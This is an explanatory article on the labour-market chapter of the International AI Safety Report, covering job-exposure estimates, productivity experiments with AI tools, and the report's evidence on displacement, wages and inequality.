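# Labour market risks in the International AI Safety Report

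## What the report concludes about AI and jobs

Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and translating. It covers these systems' capabilities, their risks and the technical methods for managing those risks. Section 2.3.1, on the labour market, covers jobs, wages and inequality.

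The project dates from the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, where the attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors. The full report of January 2025 had 96, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Its senior advisers included the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. The British government hosted part of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and they recommend no policies. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, had more than 100 expert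 contributors.

The first edition uses evidence published before 5 December 2024. After that date but before the report was published, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a much stronger model. Bengio added a note in which he wrote that these results might have implications for several risks, including labour market effects.

The International AI Safety Report covers unemployment as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It classifies unemployment as a "systemic risk", one that arises from wide use of AI across a society. An AI system can put people out of work even when it functions exactly as intended.

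### The terms, applied to one job

A translator at an agency, for example, drafts translations, checks terminology, asks clients what ambiguous clauses mean, revises, and takes responsibility for the final text. Her *exposure* is the degree to which AI could perform or speed up those tasks, whether or not anyone at the agency uses it for them.

*Automation* is the use of technology to do a task with less human work or none, as when a translation agency has software write the first draft. *Augmentation* is the use of technology to make a worker more productive at a task she still does, as when a translator writes the draft herself but uses AI to find terms and catch slips. *Complementarity* is the degree to which a job's features make AI more likely to help the worker than to replace her. It is higher for a translator of court documents who must sign for their accuracy than for one who translates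 product descriptions. *Displacement* happens if the agency dismisses a translator because software now does her tasks, but not if she leaves for a better job.

AI can take over some of workers' tasks without reducing employment. A study cited in Bengio's 2025 report found that, among US firms that reported using AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Only 5% said it had changed how many people they employed, and more than half of those changes were increases.

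### A forecast and a conditional

In the January 2025 report, Bengio and the other contributors conclude that current general-purpose AI is likely to change the nature of many existing jobs, create new ones and eliminate others. They expect the net effect on employment and wages to differ between countries, between sectors and even between workers in the same job. They base these conclusions partly on an estimate that current systems could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies.

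The International AI Safety Report concludes that if general-purpose AI comes to outperform people on many complex tasks, the effects on the labour market "would likely be profound". Some workers would benefit, but many others would probably face job losses or lower pay.

These two statements call for different tests. The forecast is so loose that almost any mixed record would fit it, and its practical use is to warn against judging AI's effects by a single national figure. The conditional statement gives no date or probability. For timing, the International AI Safety Report refers to its chapter on capabilities, which treats anything from slow to extremely rapid progress as possible.

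Later employment data bear mostly on the forecast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in an October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that aggregate effects "remain limited", with some signs of falling employment among young workers and in translation. In July 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, still saw no significant impact on the US labour market. These findings are reassuring about the systems employers were using by then, but much less informative about stronger ones.

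Stronger AI systems could affect jobs differently from earlier automation, which mostly took over physical work and routine computing. With that automation, average wages rose over the long run and employment did not suffer lasting damage, partly because new kinds of work appeared. According to Bengio's interim report, more than 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. This pattern depends on new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. General-purpose AI can be applied to complex cognitive tasks in many sectors at once. If it could also do most of the new tasks, displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move into.

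### Three factors, and the special case of agents

The International AI Safety Report concludes that the size of AI's effect on jobs depends largely on how quickly capabilities improve, how widely businesses adopt AI systems, and how demand for human labour responds to productivity gains.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that the effect of advancing AI capabilities on workers depends on how much time they have to adjust. If capabilities improve gradually over several decades, wages would probably change in small steps. Rapid gains in reliability and autonomy could, within ten years, cause sudden wage declines and force people to change jobs.

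AI adoption can lag far behind capability. Firms have to reorganise work around a new technology, which took decades in past cases, and adopting it has to be profitable. One study cited in the report found that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the vision tasks that computer vision could in principle do. Regulation, doubts about reliability and a preference for human-made goods can also slow adoption. But falling prices encourage it, and early US data showed generative AI spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had. More than 24% of American workers used it at least weekly, and one in nine used it every day at work. Use varied widely by industry, with about 18% of US businesses in the information sector reporting that they used AI of any kind, compared with 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

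Economists measure the third factor, customers' response to a lower price, by the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases of a service rise when its price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to translate a page by 10%, and the agency lowers its price by 10%.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, clients order 5% more pages. The hours of work needed become 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 of the old total, a fall of 5.5%.
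- With an elasticity of 2, clients order 20% more pages. The hours become 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08 of the old total, a rise of 8%.

The software is the same in both cases, but whether it creates or destroys work depends on the elasticity, with the break-even point just above 1. So the first two factors mainly affect how fast change comes, while this one helps determine whether translators gain or lose.

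Cheaper services can also make the whole economy grow, which raises demand for work that hasn't been automated, and new occupations can appear. But AI adds to the supply of certain skills, which lowers the wages of people who sell them. Who keeps the savings depends on market structure and labour policy. If the savings go to the agency's owners or the software company, the *labour share* (the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital) can fall even if nobody is dismissed.

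The International AI Safety Report singles out AI agents, which are general-purpose systems that carry out multi-step work towards a goal with little or no human oversight. A translator who uses a drafting tool still handles everything around the draft, whereas an agent could receive the file, query the client, translate, check and deliver. Automating the whole workflow would also save the cost of supervision, which gives firms a stronger reason to adopt agents. Agents therefore affect both of the first two factors and leave governments less time to respond.

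In January 2025 most agents were too unreliable for widespread use. Bengio and colleagues reported that by October the best systems could, half of the time, complete software and reasoning tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18-minute tasks a year before. The best agents still finished only 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. Those figures are already out of date, because by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The condition in the report's second conclusion therefore no longer looks remote.

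### Why displacement matters even if total employment holds

AI can hurt many people even if the total number of jobs stays the same. Bengio's interim report attributes this to labour market frictions. Workers need time to learn new skills, cannot always move to where the vacancies are, and may not have the skills that new jobs require. Losses also tend to fall on particular groups while the gains are spread thinly across everyone, so the transition is hard for those who lose out unless they get support.

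According to the 2025 report, displaced workers see sharp drops in earnings and consumption, and even after finding new work they earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years. Their risk of death rises by 50–100% within a year of losing the job, and by 10–15% annually for the next 20 years. The report also cites links between job loss and depression, suicide, alcohol-related disease and worse school results for the workers' children.

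The mortality figures come from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. The estimates are for men with high seniority, which the 2025 report omits. The report also simplifies how the risk changes over time. The extra risk starts high and declines sharply, and 10–15% is the level that remains after twenty years. These increases are relative, so a man with a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year would face a 6 in 1,000 chance at the top of the range. *Job Displacement and Mortality* estimates that increases of the long-run size, if permanent, would shorten the life of a worker displaced at forty by 1.0 to 1.5 years.

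It is uncertain how far this applies to jobs lost to AI. Sullivan and von Wachter found that lower and less stable earnings could explain an important part of the effect, and that could be true whatever caused the dismissal. But long-serving men in Pennsylvania forty years ago are a poor comparison for a translator in her twenties, who has less seniority to lose and more years to retrain. The figures are good evidence that losing a long-held job can do lasting damage, but they can't be used to estimate how many people AI will displace.

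People who keep their jobs may also be worse off. Employers already use narrower AI systems to assign tasks and monitor performance in warehouses and call centres, which often harms workers' wellbeing. The International AI Safety Report expects more capable AI to increase that risk.

### What nobody had measured, and what economists dispute

The International AI Safety Report identifies several main gaps in the evidence. There were no comprehensive studies of long-run effects on employment and wages, partly because the technology was so new and partly because its effects are hard to separate from other influences on the labour market. Data on adoption outside the United States were limited, although one survey of over 15,000 workers in 16 countries found that 55% used generative AI at least weekly. There was also too little information on newly created jobs for governments to know what to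 retrain people for.

The International AI Safety Report treats the fourth gap as the most important for policymakers. There was little evidence about which measures protect workers during such a transition. Retraining is the usual proposal, and the report cites a 2016 evaluation of US public programmes for job seekers and dislocated workers as evidence of its weak record. That evaluation reported effects after 15 months, a short period compared with earnings losses that can last 20 years. AI may also change the skills that employers want faster than a course can teach them.

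Some economists, such as Anton Korinek, think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years. Others, including Daron Acemoglu, do not believe that a sudden, large change is imminent. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, how much human work it could ultimately do, and how quickly firms would adopt it. Better statistics on today's jobs would not settle this, because an economist who expects agents to handle most office work by 2030 and one who expects modest tools can agree on every employment figure published so far.

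### From "relatively fringe" to "controversial"

Between May 2024 and January 2025 the authors changed how they describe the most drastic of these views.

| Subject | Bengio's interim report, May 2024 | Bengio's full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A collapse in demand for human work | "relatively fringe" among economists | "controversial" |
| The next decade | Many economists expect modest economic effects; some expect substantial ones | Some think widespread automation and wage declines possible; others see no imminent step-change |
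| New jobs offsetting lost ones | Among the key points of the labour section | In the executive summary, but not among the section's key points |

The first row compares claims of slightly different scope. The interim wording concerns "extreme scenarios" of a dramatic decline in labour demand, while the later wording also covers the milder claim that automation may lower average wages or employment past some level of capability. More economists could accept the milder claim, since it does not require them to expect work to disappear.

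Calling a view "fringe" also means that few people hold it, while calling it "controversial" means only that others contest it. In the second row, "many" against "some" likewise became "some" against "others". Neither edition cites a poll of economists for these descriptions, so the change is weak evidence that opinion in the profession had moved. The later edition does give less reassurance than the earlier one, even though Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the expert panel, had recorded his concern that the interim report was already "excessively negative" in tone.

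## How to read estimates of exposed jobs

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) bases much of its forecast about jobs on exposure studies, including the one behind the 60% figure for advanced economies. Researchers make these estimates by taking a description of each occupation, judging how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and counting the workers in the occupations that score highly. Their choices in this process can change the total from a few per cent of workers to half.

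### From a list of tasks to a share of workers

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect work in the United States. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations using 19,265 tasks. O\*NET also links most tasks to broader activities that several occupations can share, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions".

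Raters then gave each task or activity one of three labels:

- *No exposure*: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- *Direct exposure*: the model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar interface, could cut the time needed by at least half.
- *Exposure with added software*: the model alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could.

Quality has to stay the same, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold for time saved is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task therefore counts as unexposed if AI would cut the time it takes by 40%, and a task that AI could take over completely counts the same as one where it would only halve the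 time.

The human raters were the authors and some contractors who had experience reviewing model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated the shared activities, often without knowing which occupations these belonged to. This caused some odd results, since a casino cashier and an online merchant both "execute sales", but only the merchant does it entirely on a computer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also rated every task, together with its occupation.

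Eloundou and colleagues turn task labels into a score for each occupation by adding up its exposed tasks in three ways. A directly exposed task always counts as one. A task that needs added software counts as zero in the score they call α (alpha), one half in β (beta) and one in ζ (zeta).

In an invented example, an assistant in an insurer's claims office has 20 tasks of equal weight. Three, such as drafting routine letters, are directly exposed. Eight, such as checking a claim against the customer's policy, would be exposed only with software that connects the model to the insurer's records. The other nine, such as inspecting damaged goods, are not exposed.

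- α = 3/20 = 0.15
- β = (3 + 0.5 × 8)/20 = 0.35
- ζ = (3 + 8)/20 = 0.55

The study's best-known result is that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks affected, and 19% are in occupations with at least 50% affected. Both figures use β. The claims assistant's job would meet the 10% threshold on all three scores, but the 50% threshold only on ζ. In the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations that meet the 50% threshold is 3% on α and 49% on ζ.

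The 19% figure is a compromise between two very different numbers. It counts tasks that need added software at half weight, which Eloundou and colleagues chose, rather than measured, to allow for the extra investment that the software would require. The half weight also makes the usual wording of the result misleading, because a job would score only 0.5 on β if AI could speed up every task in it, but always with added software. The share of workers for whom AI could speed up at least half of their tasks, with or without added software, is closer to 49%.

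Most of the exposure comes from the added software. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that workers could do about 15% of all US tasks much faster at the same quality with a language model alone, and 47–56% with software built on top of it. Translation is an exception, since the human raters gave interpreters and translators 76.5% on α, the highest α of any occupation, and 82% on β.

### Where the 60% comes from

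The 60% figure comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Instead of rating tasks, the note uses an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, which measures how far 10 applications of AI overlap with 52 human abilities. The index weights each ability by its importance and complexity in a given occupation, so an occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities that AI applications also have.

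The IMF note treats an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median. The 60% therefore means that 60% of workers in advanced economies have jobs in the more exposed half of occupations. Because this method only ranks occupations against each other, the 60% doesn't measure how much of anyone's job AI could do, and it would stay the same if AI became twice as good at everything. The figure is good evidence that rich countries have more of the office and professional work that AI is best suited to. The same method gives almost 70% for the United Kingdom and 26% for India.

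In their IMF note, Cazzaniga and colleagues then divide the exposed jobs by complementarity, again at the median. They use a second index, by Pizzinelli and others, based on O\*NET's descriptions of the skills a job requires and the setting in which people do it. A job scores higher if, for example, its decisions are critical and its errors have grave consequences, because societies are then less likely to let AI act without supervision. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but few countries would let software hand down rulings, so Cazzaniga and colleagues expect AI to help judges and consider clerks at greater risk of displacement.

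| Country group | High exposure, more likely to be helped | High exposure, more at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The figures in the first two columns are much less certain than their precision suggests. Pizzinelli and others decided case by case which features of a job would protect it, and Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people get used to it. They also warn that a worker in the "helped" column can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI, or if higher productivity means employers need fewer people in that occupation. For most of the 142 countries in the analysis, the method assumes that people in the same broad occupational group do the same tasks everywhere.

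Bengio's 2025 report states that 60% of current jobs in advanced economies "could be affected by today's general-purpose AI systems". The IMF note does not support that wording. Despite the note's title, its exposure index covers AI in general, including specialised systems that do one thing, such as recognising patterns. The index is also older than ChatGPT.

The error may not change the ranking much. Felten and co-authors later adjusted their index for generative AI, and *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adjustment caused no major shift in which occupations were exposed. However, it also concludes that even the adjusted index cannot isolate what generative AI can do. It would have been more accurate for Bengio's report to say that 60% of workers in advanced economies are in occupations relatively exposed to AI of some kind.

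### Women's jobs and the ILO's revision

The report's claim that AI threatens twice as large a share of women's jobs as of men's comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023) estimated how exposed occupations worldwide are to generative AI, particularly GPT-4. It predicted that AI would mostly augment jobs and rarely automate them. The main exception was clerical work, which employs many women. In high-income countries, 7.8% of women's jobs and 2.9% of men's were in the category with high automation potential.

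GPT-4 produced the 2023 scores. For the 2025 revision, Gmyrek and colleagues surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland, who judged how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks from their own broad occupational groups. Experts reviewed a large sample of these scores and adjusted them. An AI model then used the results to predict scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

Exposed occupations fall into four levels, based on the average score of their tasks and how much those scores vary. To reach the top level, an occupation needs an average of at least 0.6, and the average minus the standard deviation (a measure of spread) must be at least 0.5. An occupation averaging 0.65 therefore qualifies only if its standard deviation is 0.15 or less. These conditions select jobs such as data entry, where AI could do most of the tasks, leaving little for a person.

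The ILO estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to AI, and 3.3% are in occupations at the highest level of exposure. That level covers 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, it covers 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's. The gap between women and men cited in the 2025 safety report therefore also appears with a much more careful method. The rise from 7.8% to 9.6% for women in high-income countries doesn't necessarily mean that AI's abilities grew, because the ILO also changed its categories.

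In 2023, tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments scored as high as 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues later lowered the scores for clerical work, after two years of experience with the tools showed that many of these tasks still took a lot of human effort. They raised the scores for web developers, financial analysts and translators, partly because models could by then handle images and sound and carry out some multi-step tasks.

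In rich countries, the ILO classes 34% of employment as exposed, counting all four of its exposure levels, while the IMF classes 60% as exposed. The two estimates are compatible because the ILO counts occupations whose scores pass a fixed threshold, while the IMF counts those in the upper half of a ranking.

### How exposure estimates mislead

The most common mistake is to read exposure as job loss. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. If the claims assistant's three directly exposed tasks take up 30% of the working week and AI halves the time they need, the office saves 15% of the assistant's hours. The insurer might then cut staff, process more claims or reduce its backlog, and the score doesn't show which. A job with a middling score can still be at risk because, as Gmyrek and colleagues point out, automating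 only some tasks can reduce the number of workers an employer needs.

Even the organisations that produce these estimates can describe them imprecisely. Announcing a brief on women's work in March 2026, the ILO wrote of "29% of women's jobs at risk", compared with 16% of men's. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* describes the 29% more exactly as the share of female-dominated occupations that are exposed. The figure is not a forecast of job losses. It is also not a share of women, because an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions, and some of the workers in these occupations are men.

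Estimates also depend on whether researchers add up wages or jobs. Bouquet (2026) calculated that tasks exposed to software built on language models make up about 52% of the US wage bill but 42% of employment. The first figure is more useful for judging how much money is at stake, and the second for judging how many people are affected.

The scores also depend heavily on who does the rating. The human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* put 15 occupations at full exposure on ζ, and GPT-4's ratings put 86 there. The two sets of raters agreed on 80.8% of labels for direct exposure, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in that category. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure, compared with 0.59 on β and 0.65 on ζ. Agreement was better for whole occupations than for single tasks. Rewording the instructions also changed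 many of GPT-4's answers, and its two sets of β labels matched 76% of the time.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations. The Polish survey is better in that respect, though workers may misjudge what AI can do. Estimates can differ even more between methods. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that different methods often lead to contradictory conclusions. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier version of the Felten index (the index behind the IMF's 60%) and found the two mostly uncorrelated after controlling for pay and several other measures.

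The 2023 ratings are also out of date. Raters judged a model that worked with text and code, and counted image abilities only as added software. Companies have since built much of the software that was then hypothetical. If all of it now existed for the claims assistant, the tasks that needed it would count fully instead of half, and the job's score would rise from 0.35 to 0.55 without any change in the original labels. AI agents may also be able to do some of the nine tasks rated as unexposed. The 2023 figures probably understate what AI can do in late 2026, although the ILO's revised view of meeting notes shows that early ratings could also be too high.

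None of the three estimates accounts for whether firms would find AI worth using. The IMF note leaves out the speed and cost of adoption. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit, assuming employers fully adopt the technology, and list electricity, broadband, digital skills and price among the obstacles. These obstacles matter most in poorer countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), another ILO paper, concludes from the mix of occupations that developing economies face less automation than rich ones but have similar potential for augmentation. Workers without reliable internet cannot realise that potential.

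### Measuring use instead

Researchers have begun to fill this gap with records of what people use AI for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory double the speed at which it is done and if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. It gets full weight when Claude does it automatically and half weight when a person does it with Claude's help. The researchers then take an average across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

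Coverage was far below the theoretical maximum. Judging by the β score, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed coverage was 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%. Some 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had no coverage. Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal constraints, special software or the need for a person to check the result can keep a feasible task out of the data.

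However, part of the gap comes from how Anthropic built the measure. The half weight for assisted work lowers the observed figure, which also excludes the use of ChatGPT and other companies' systems. A low score can therefore mean that workers in an occupation use little AI, or only that they use little Claude. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which builds its own measure from the configurations of AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, points out that a usage record does not establish that a worker has come to rely on AI.

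About 97% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed was for tasks that the old ratings had marked as exposed, either directly or with added software. Only about half of all tasks have those labels, so the ratings did much better than chance. This shows that people seldom use Claude for tasks rated as not exposed, but it doesn't show how many of the exposed tasks they will ever use it for.

Observed exposure can't serve as a further check on the ratings, because a task rated unsuitable scores zero no matter how often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this objection to a hybrid score that combines theoretical ratings with usage, and concludes that the score is not independent evidence of adoption.

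Better tests compare exposure with separate data on use, and across countries the two match closely. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that national exposure alone statistically accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in ChatGPT use and 61% in Microsoft's measure of AI adoption. In the fitted relationship for Claude, a rise of 0.10 in a country's exposure went with twelve times as much use per working-age person. Exposure probably did not cause all of that difference, because countries with many office jobs also tend to be rich and well connected, and their residents can more easily pay for a subscription.

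Comparisons between occupations avoid some of this problem. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used survey answers from 143 occupations. Reported use of generative AI averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%. The scores from *GPTs are GPTs* tracked these differences closely, but the 2025 paper's own measure of exposure to earlier machine learning did not explain them. That measure is not the Felten index, but the result is a reason to be wary of using an index from 2021 to predict who will be affected by today's systems.

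*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the exposure of a European worker's occupation strongly predicted whether that worker used generative AI at work. But some people used it even in the least exposed occupations. For example, a cook might ask a chatbot to plan next week's order even if a rater would mark none of the cook's tasks as exposed.

Exposure scores may also reflect something broader than AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) checked whether a generative AI index also predicted the use of other technologies, including automated machinery, which it should not predict. The paper compared workers within the same broad occupational class so that the result would not merely reflect the difference between professional and manual jobs. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who argue that exposure measures are closely linked to other software and to remote work. If they are right,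 a high score partly identifies people who work at a computer, and AI is only one possible cause when employment falls in highly exposed jobs.

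## What productivity experiments show about pay and inequality

Usage records can show that a cook or a programmer uses AI, but not how much more work they get done. To measure that, researchers compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. The 2025 International AI Safety Report cites several such comparisons. The two most relevant to pay gaps were in customer support and professional writing.

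### Support workers with suggested replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The AI tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, monitored each chat and suggested replies and help pages. Its developer had trained it on past chats, marking which ones came from the company's best performers. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

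The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Two people ran all the training sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that someone was always free to answer customers. As a result, some workers had the tool while close colleagues did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers without it. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between workers, which is essential because those who got the tool had resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting it, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The design is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who went first, but the gains were similar among 22 workers whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

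The main measure, the number of customer problems a worker resolved per hour, rose by 0.30 from a base of 1.97, or 15%. The 14% in Bengio's report comes from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the 15% from the version they published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

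Almost all of the gain went to less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and their customers became slightly less satisfied. With the tool, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience did without it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the habits of the best workers to the rest. Weaker workers' chats came to resemble those of stronger workers. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they got it, so they had probably learned something from it.

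The company typically paid an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers said bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. The tool would have raised novices' earnings if the targets stayed the same, but it might not have raised anyone's if managers increased them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, the company's total demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. The best workers may also have a grievance, because their chats help to train a tool that erodes their advantage.

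### Writers with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang randomly assigned access to a generative AI tool. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, and could earn bonuses for quality.

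Everyone did the first task without being offered ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang then had a randomly chosen half sign up for it and let them use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. Experienced professionals from the participants' occupations graded the work without knowing which group it came from.

ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised quality by 18%. People who had scored badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had scored well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT but only 0.14 in the group with it, so a writer's own ability was a much poorer guide to the quality of the finished text when ChatGPT was available.

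The weaker writers caught up mainly because ChatGPT did most of the writing for everyone. A third of the people offered it said they had submitted its text unedited, and most of those who did edit spent no more than two minutes on it. Their grades were no better than those for raw ChatGPT output. An employer who gets much the same text from a strong writer and a weak one has less reason to pay the strong one more, and may question whether the work requires either of them. Noy and Zhang considered the result compatible with both augmentation and displacement of workers.

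The experiments also did not measure wages or hiring, since participants worked alone on short tasks for bonuses set by the researchers. An experiment of under an hour also cannot show how skills change over several years. Other evidence on skill is mixed. The support workers kept some of their improvement when their AI tool broke down, but Bengio's report cites a study in which people could no longer do most of what ChatGPT had enabled them to do once they lost access to it. The 2026 edition cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

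### From test tasks to ordinary work

Bengio's report also cites a 55.8% speed-up in programming. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server. About half could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among the 70 who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. The 55.8% is the reduction in time, so finishers with Copilot worked more than twice as fast. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The researchers checked code quality only with twelve automatic tests. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

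In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested much more realistic work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

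Differences in the tasks help explain the two trials' conflicting results. Copilot's training data probably contained many programs like the toy server, and the freelancers wrote it almost from scratch. METR's developers had to meet high standards on projects they knew very well, which averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would slow down the same developers.

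Later tools probably sped developers up. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer AI and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, time per task fell by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and likely to understate the benefit, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty hours by hand.

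Other ways of measuring the gain have problems too. METR has since surveyed people about it, but warns that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026), as the first trial had shown. Counting output can also mislead. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers whose individual output rose, while bugs per developer and code review time rose several times faster.

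For work in general, the 2026 edition of the safety report puts the usual productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments, with outliers on both sides. Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled the early studies in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and found an average gain of 17%. Controlled studies probably give higher figures partly because researchers choose tasks that suit AI. A manager who spends a quarter of the week writing and saves 40% of that time saves 10% of the week.

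Results can differ even within one occupation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI improved customer service workers' exchanges with customers at China's Alibaba, but did not resolve more of the underlying problems and disrupted the work of the top performers. For a whole job that suits AI, a gain of around 15% is still a more sensible starting point than 55.8%, though it may well be too low for current tools. One study cited in Bengio's report found that translators finished certain tasks 12.3% faster with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model that assisted them.

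### A source that MIT disowned

MIT has since disavowed one of the productivity studies cited in Bengio's report. In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper on AI, scientific discovery and product innovation. Bengio's report cited it for "large productivity impacts" of specialised AI on discovery. After an internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy rules prevented it from publishing the review's outcome. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, also said that nobody should rely on its findings. Acemoglu had been a senior adviser to the safety report.

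The labour assessment is only slightly weaker without the paper, which it used in a single sentence to suggest that general-purpose AI might increase such gains across research and development. None of the conclusions about jobs, wages or inequality depended on it. Without the paper, the report's statement that AI is "poised to drive gains in science and R&D" rests mainly on the high exposure of research jobs, which is weak support. MIT began its review in early February 2025, after the safety report had come out, so the report's contributors could not have known the result. But they had relied on a preprint that was only weeks old and had not passed peer review.

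### How a gain reaches pay

Suppose that 100 support workers become 15% more productive, a productivity ratio A of 1.15. Each solved problem now takes 1/A, or 87%, of the labour it took before. If the price falls in step with costs, it also drops to 87% of its old level. With an elasticity of demand ε, customers then buy A^ε times as much help. Multiplying this increase in demand by the labour needed per problem, 1/A, shows that total labour needed changes by a factor of A^(ε−1).

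- At ε = 0.5, customers buy 7% more and the firm needs 93 workers, a fall of about 7%.
- At ε = 2, customers buy 32% more and the firm needs 115 workers, a rise of 15%.
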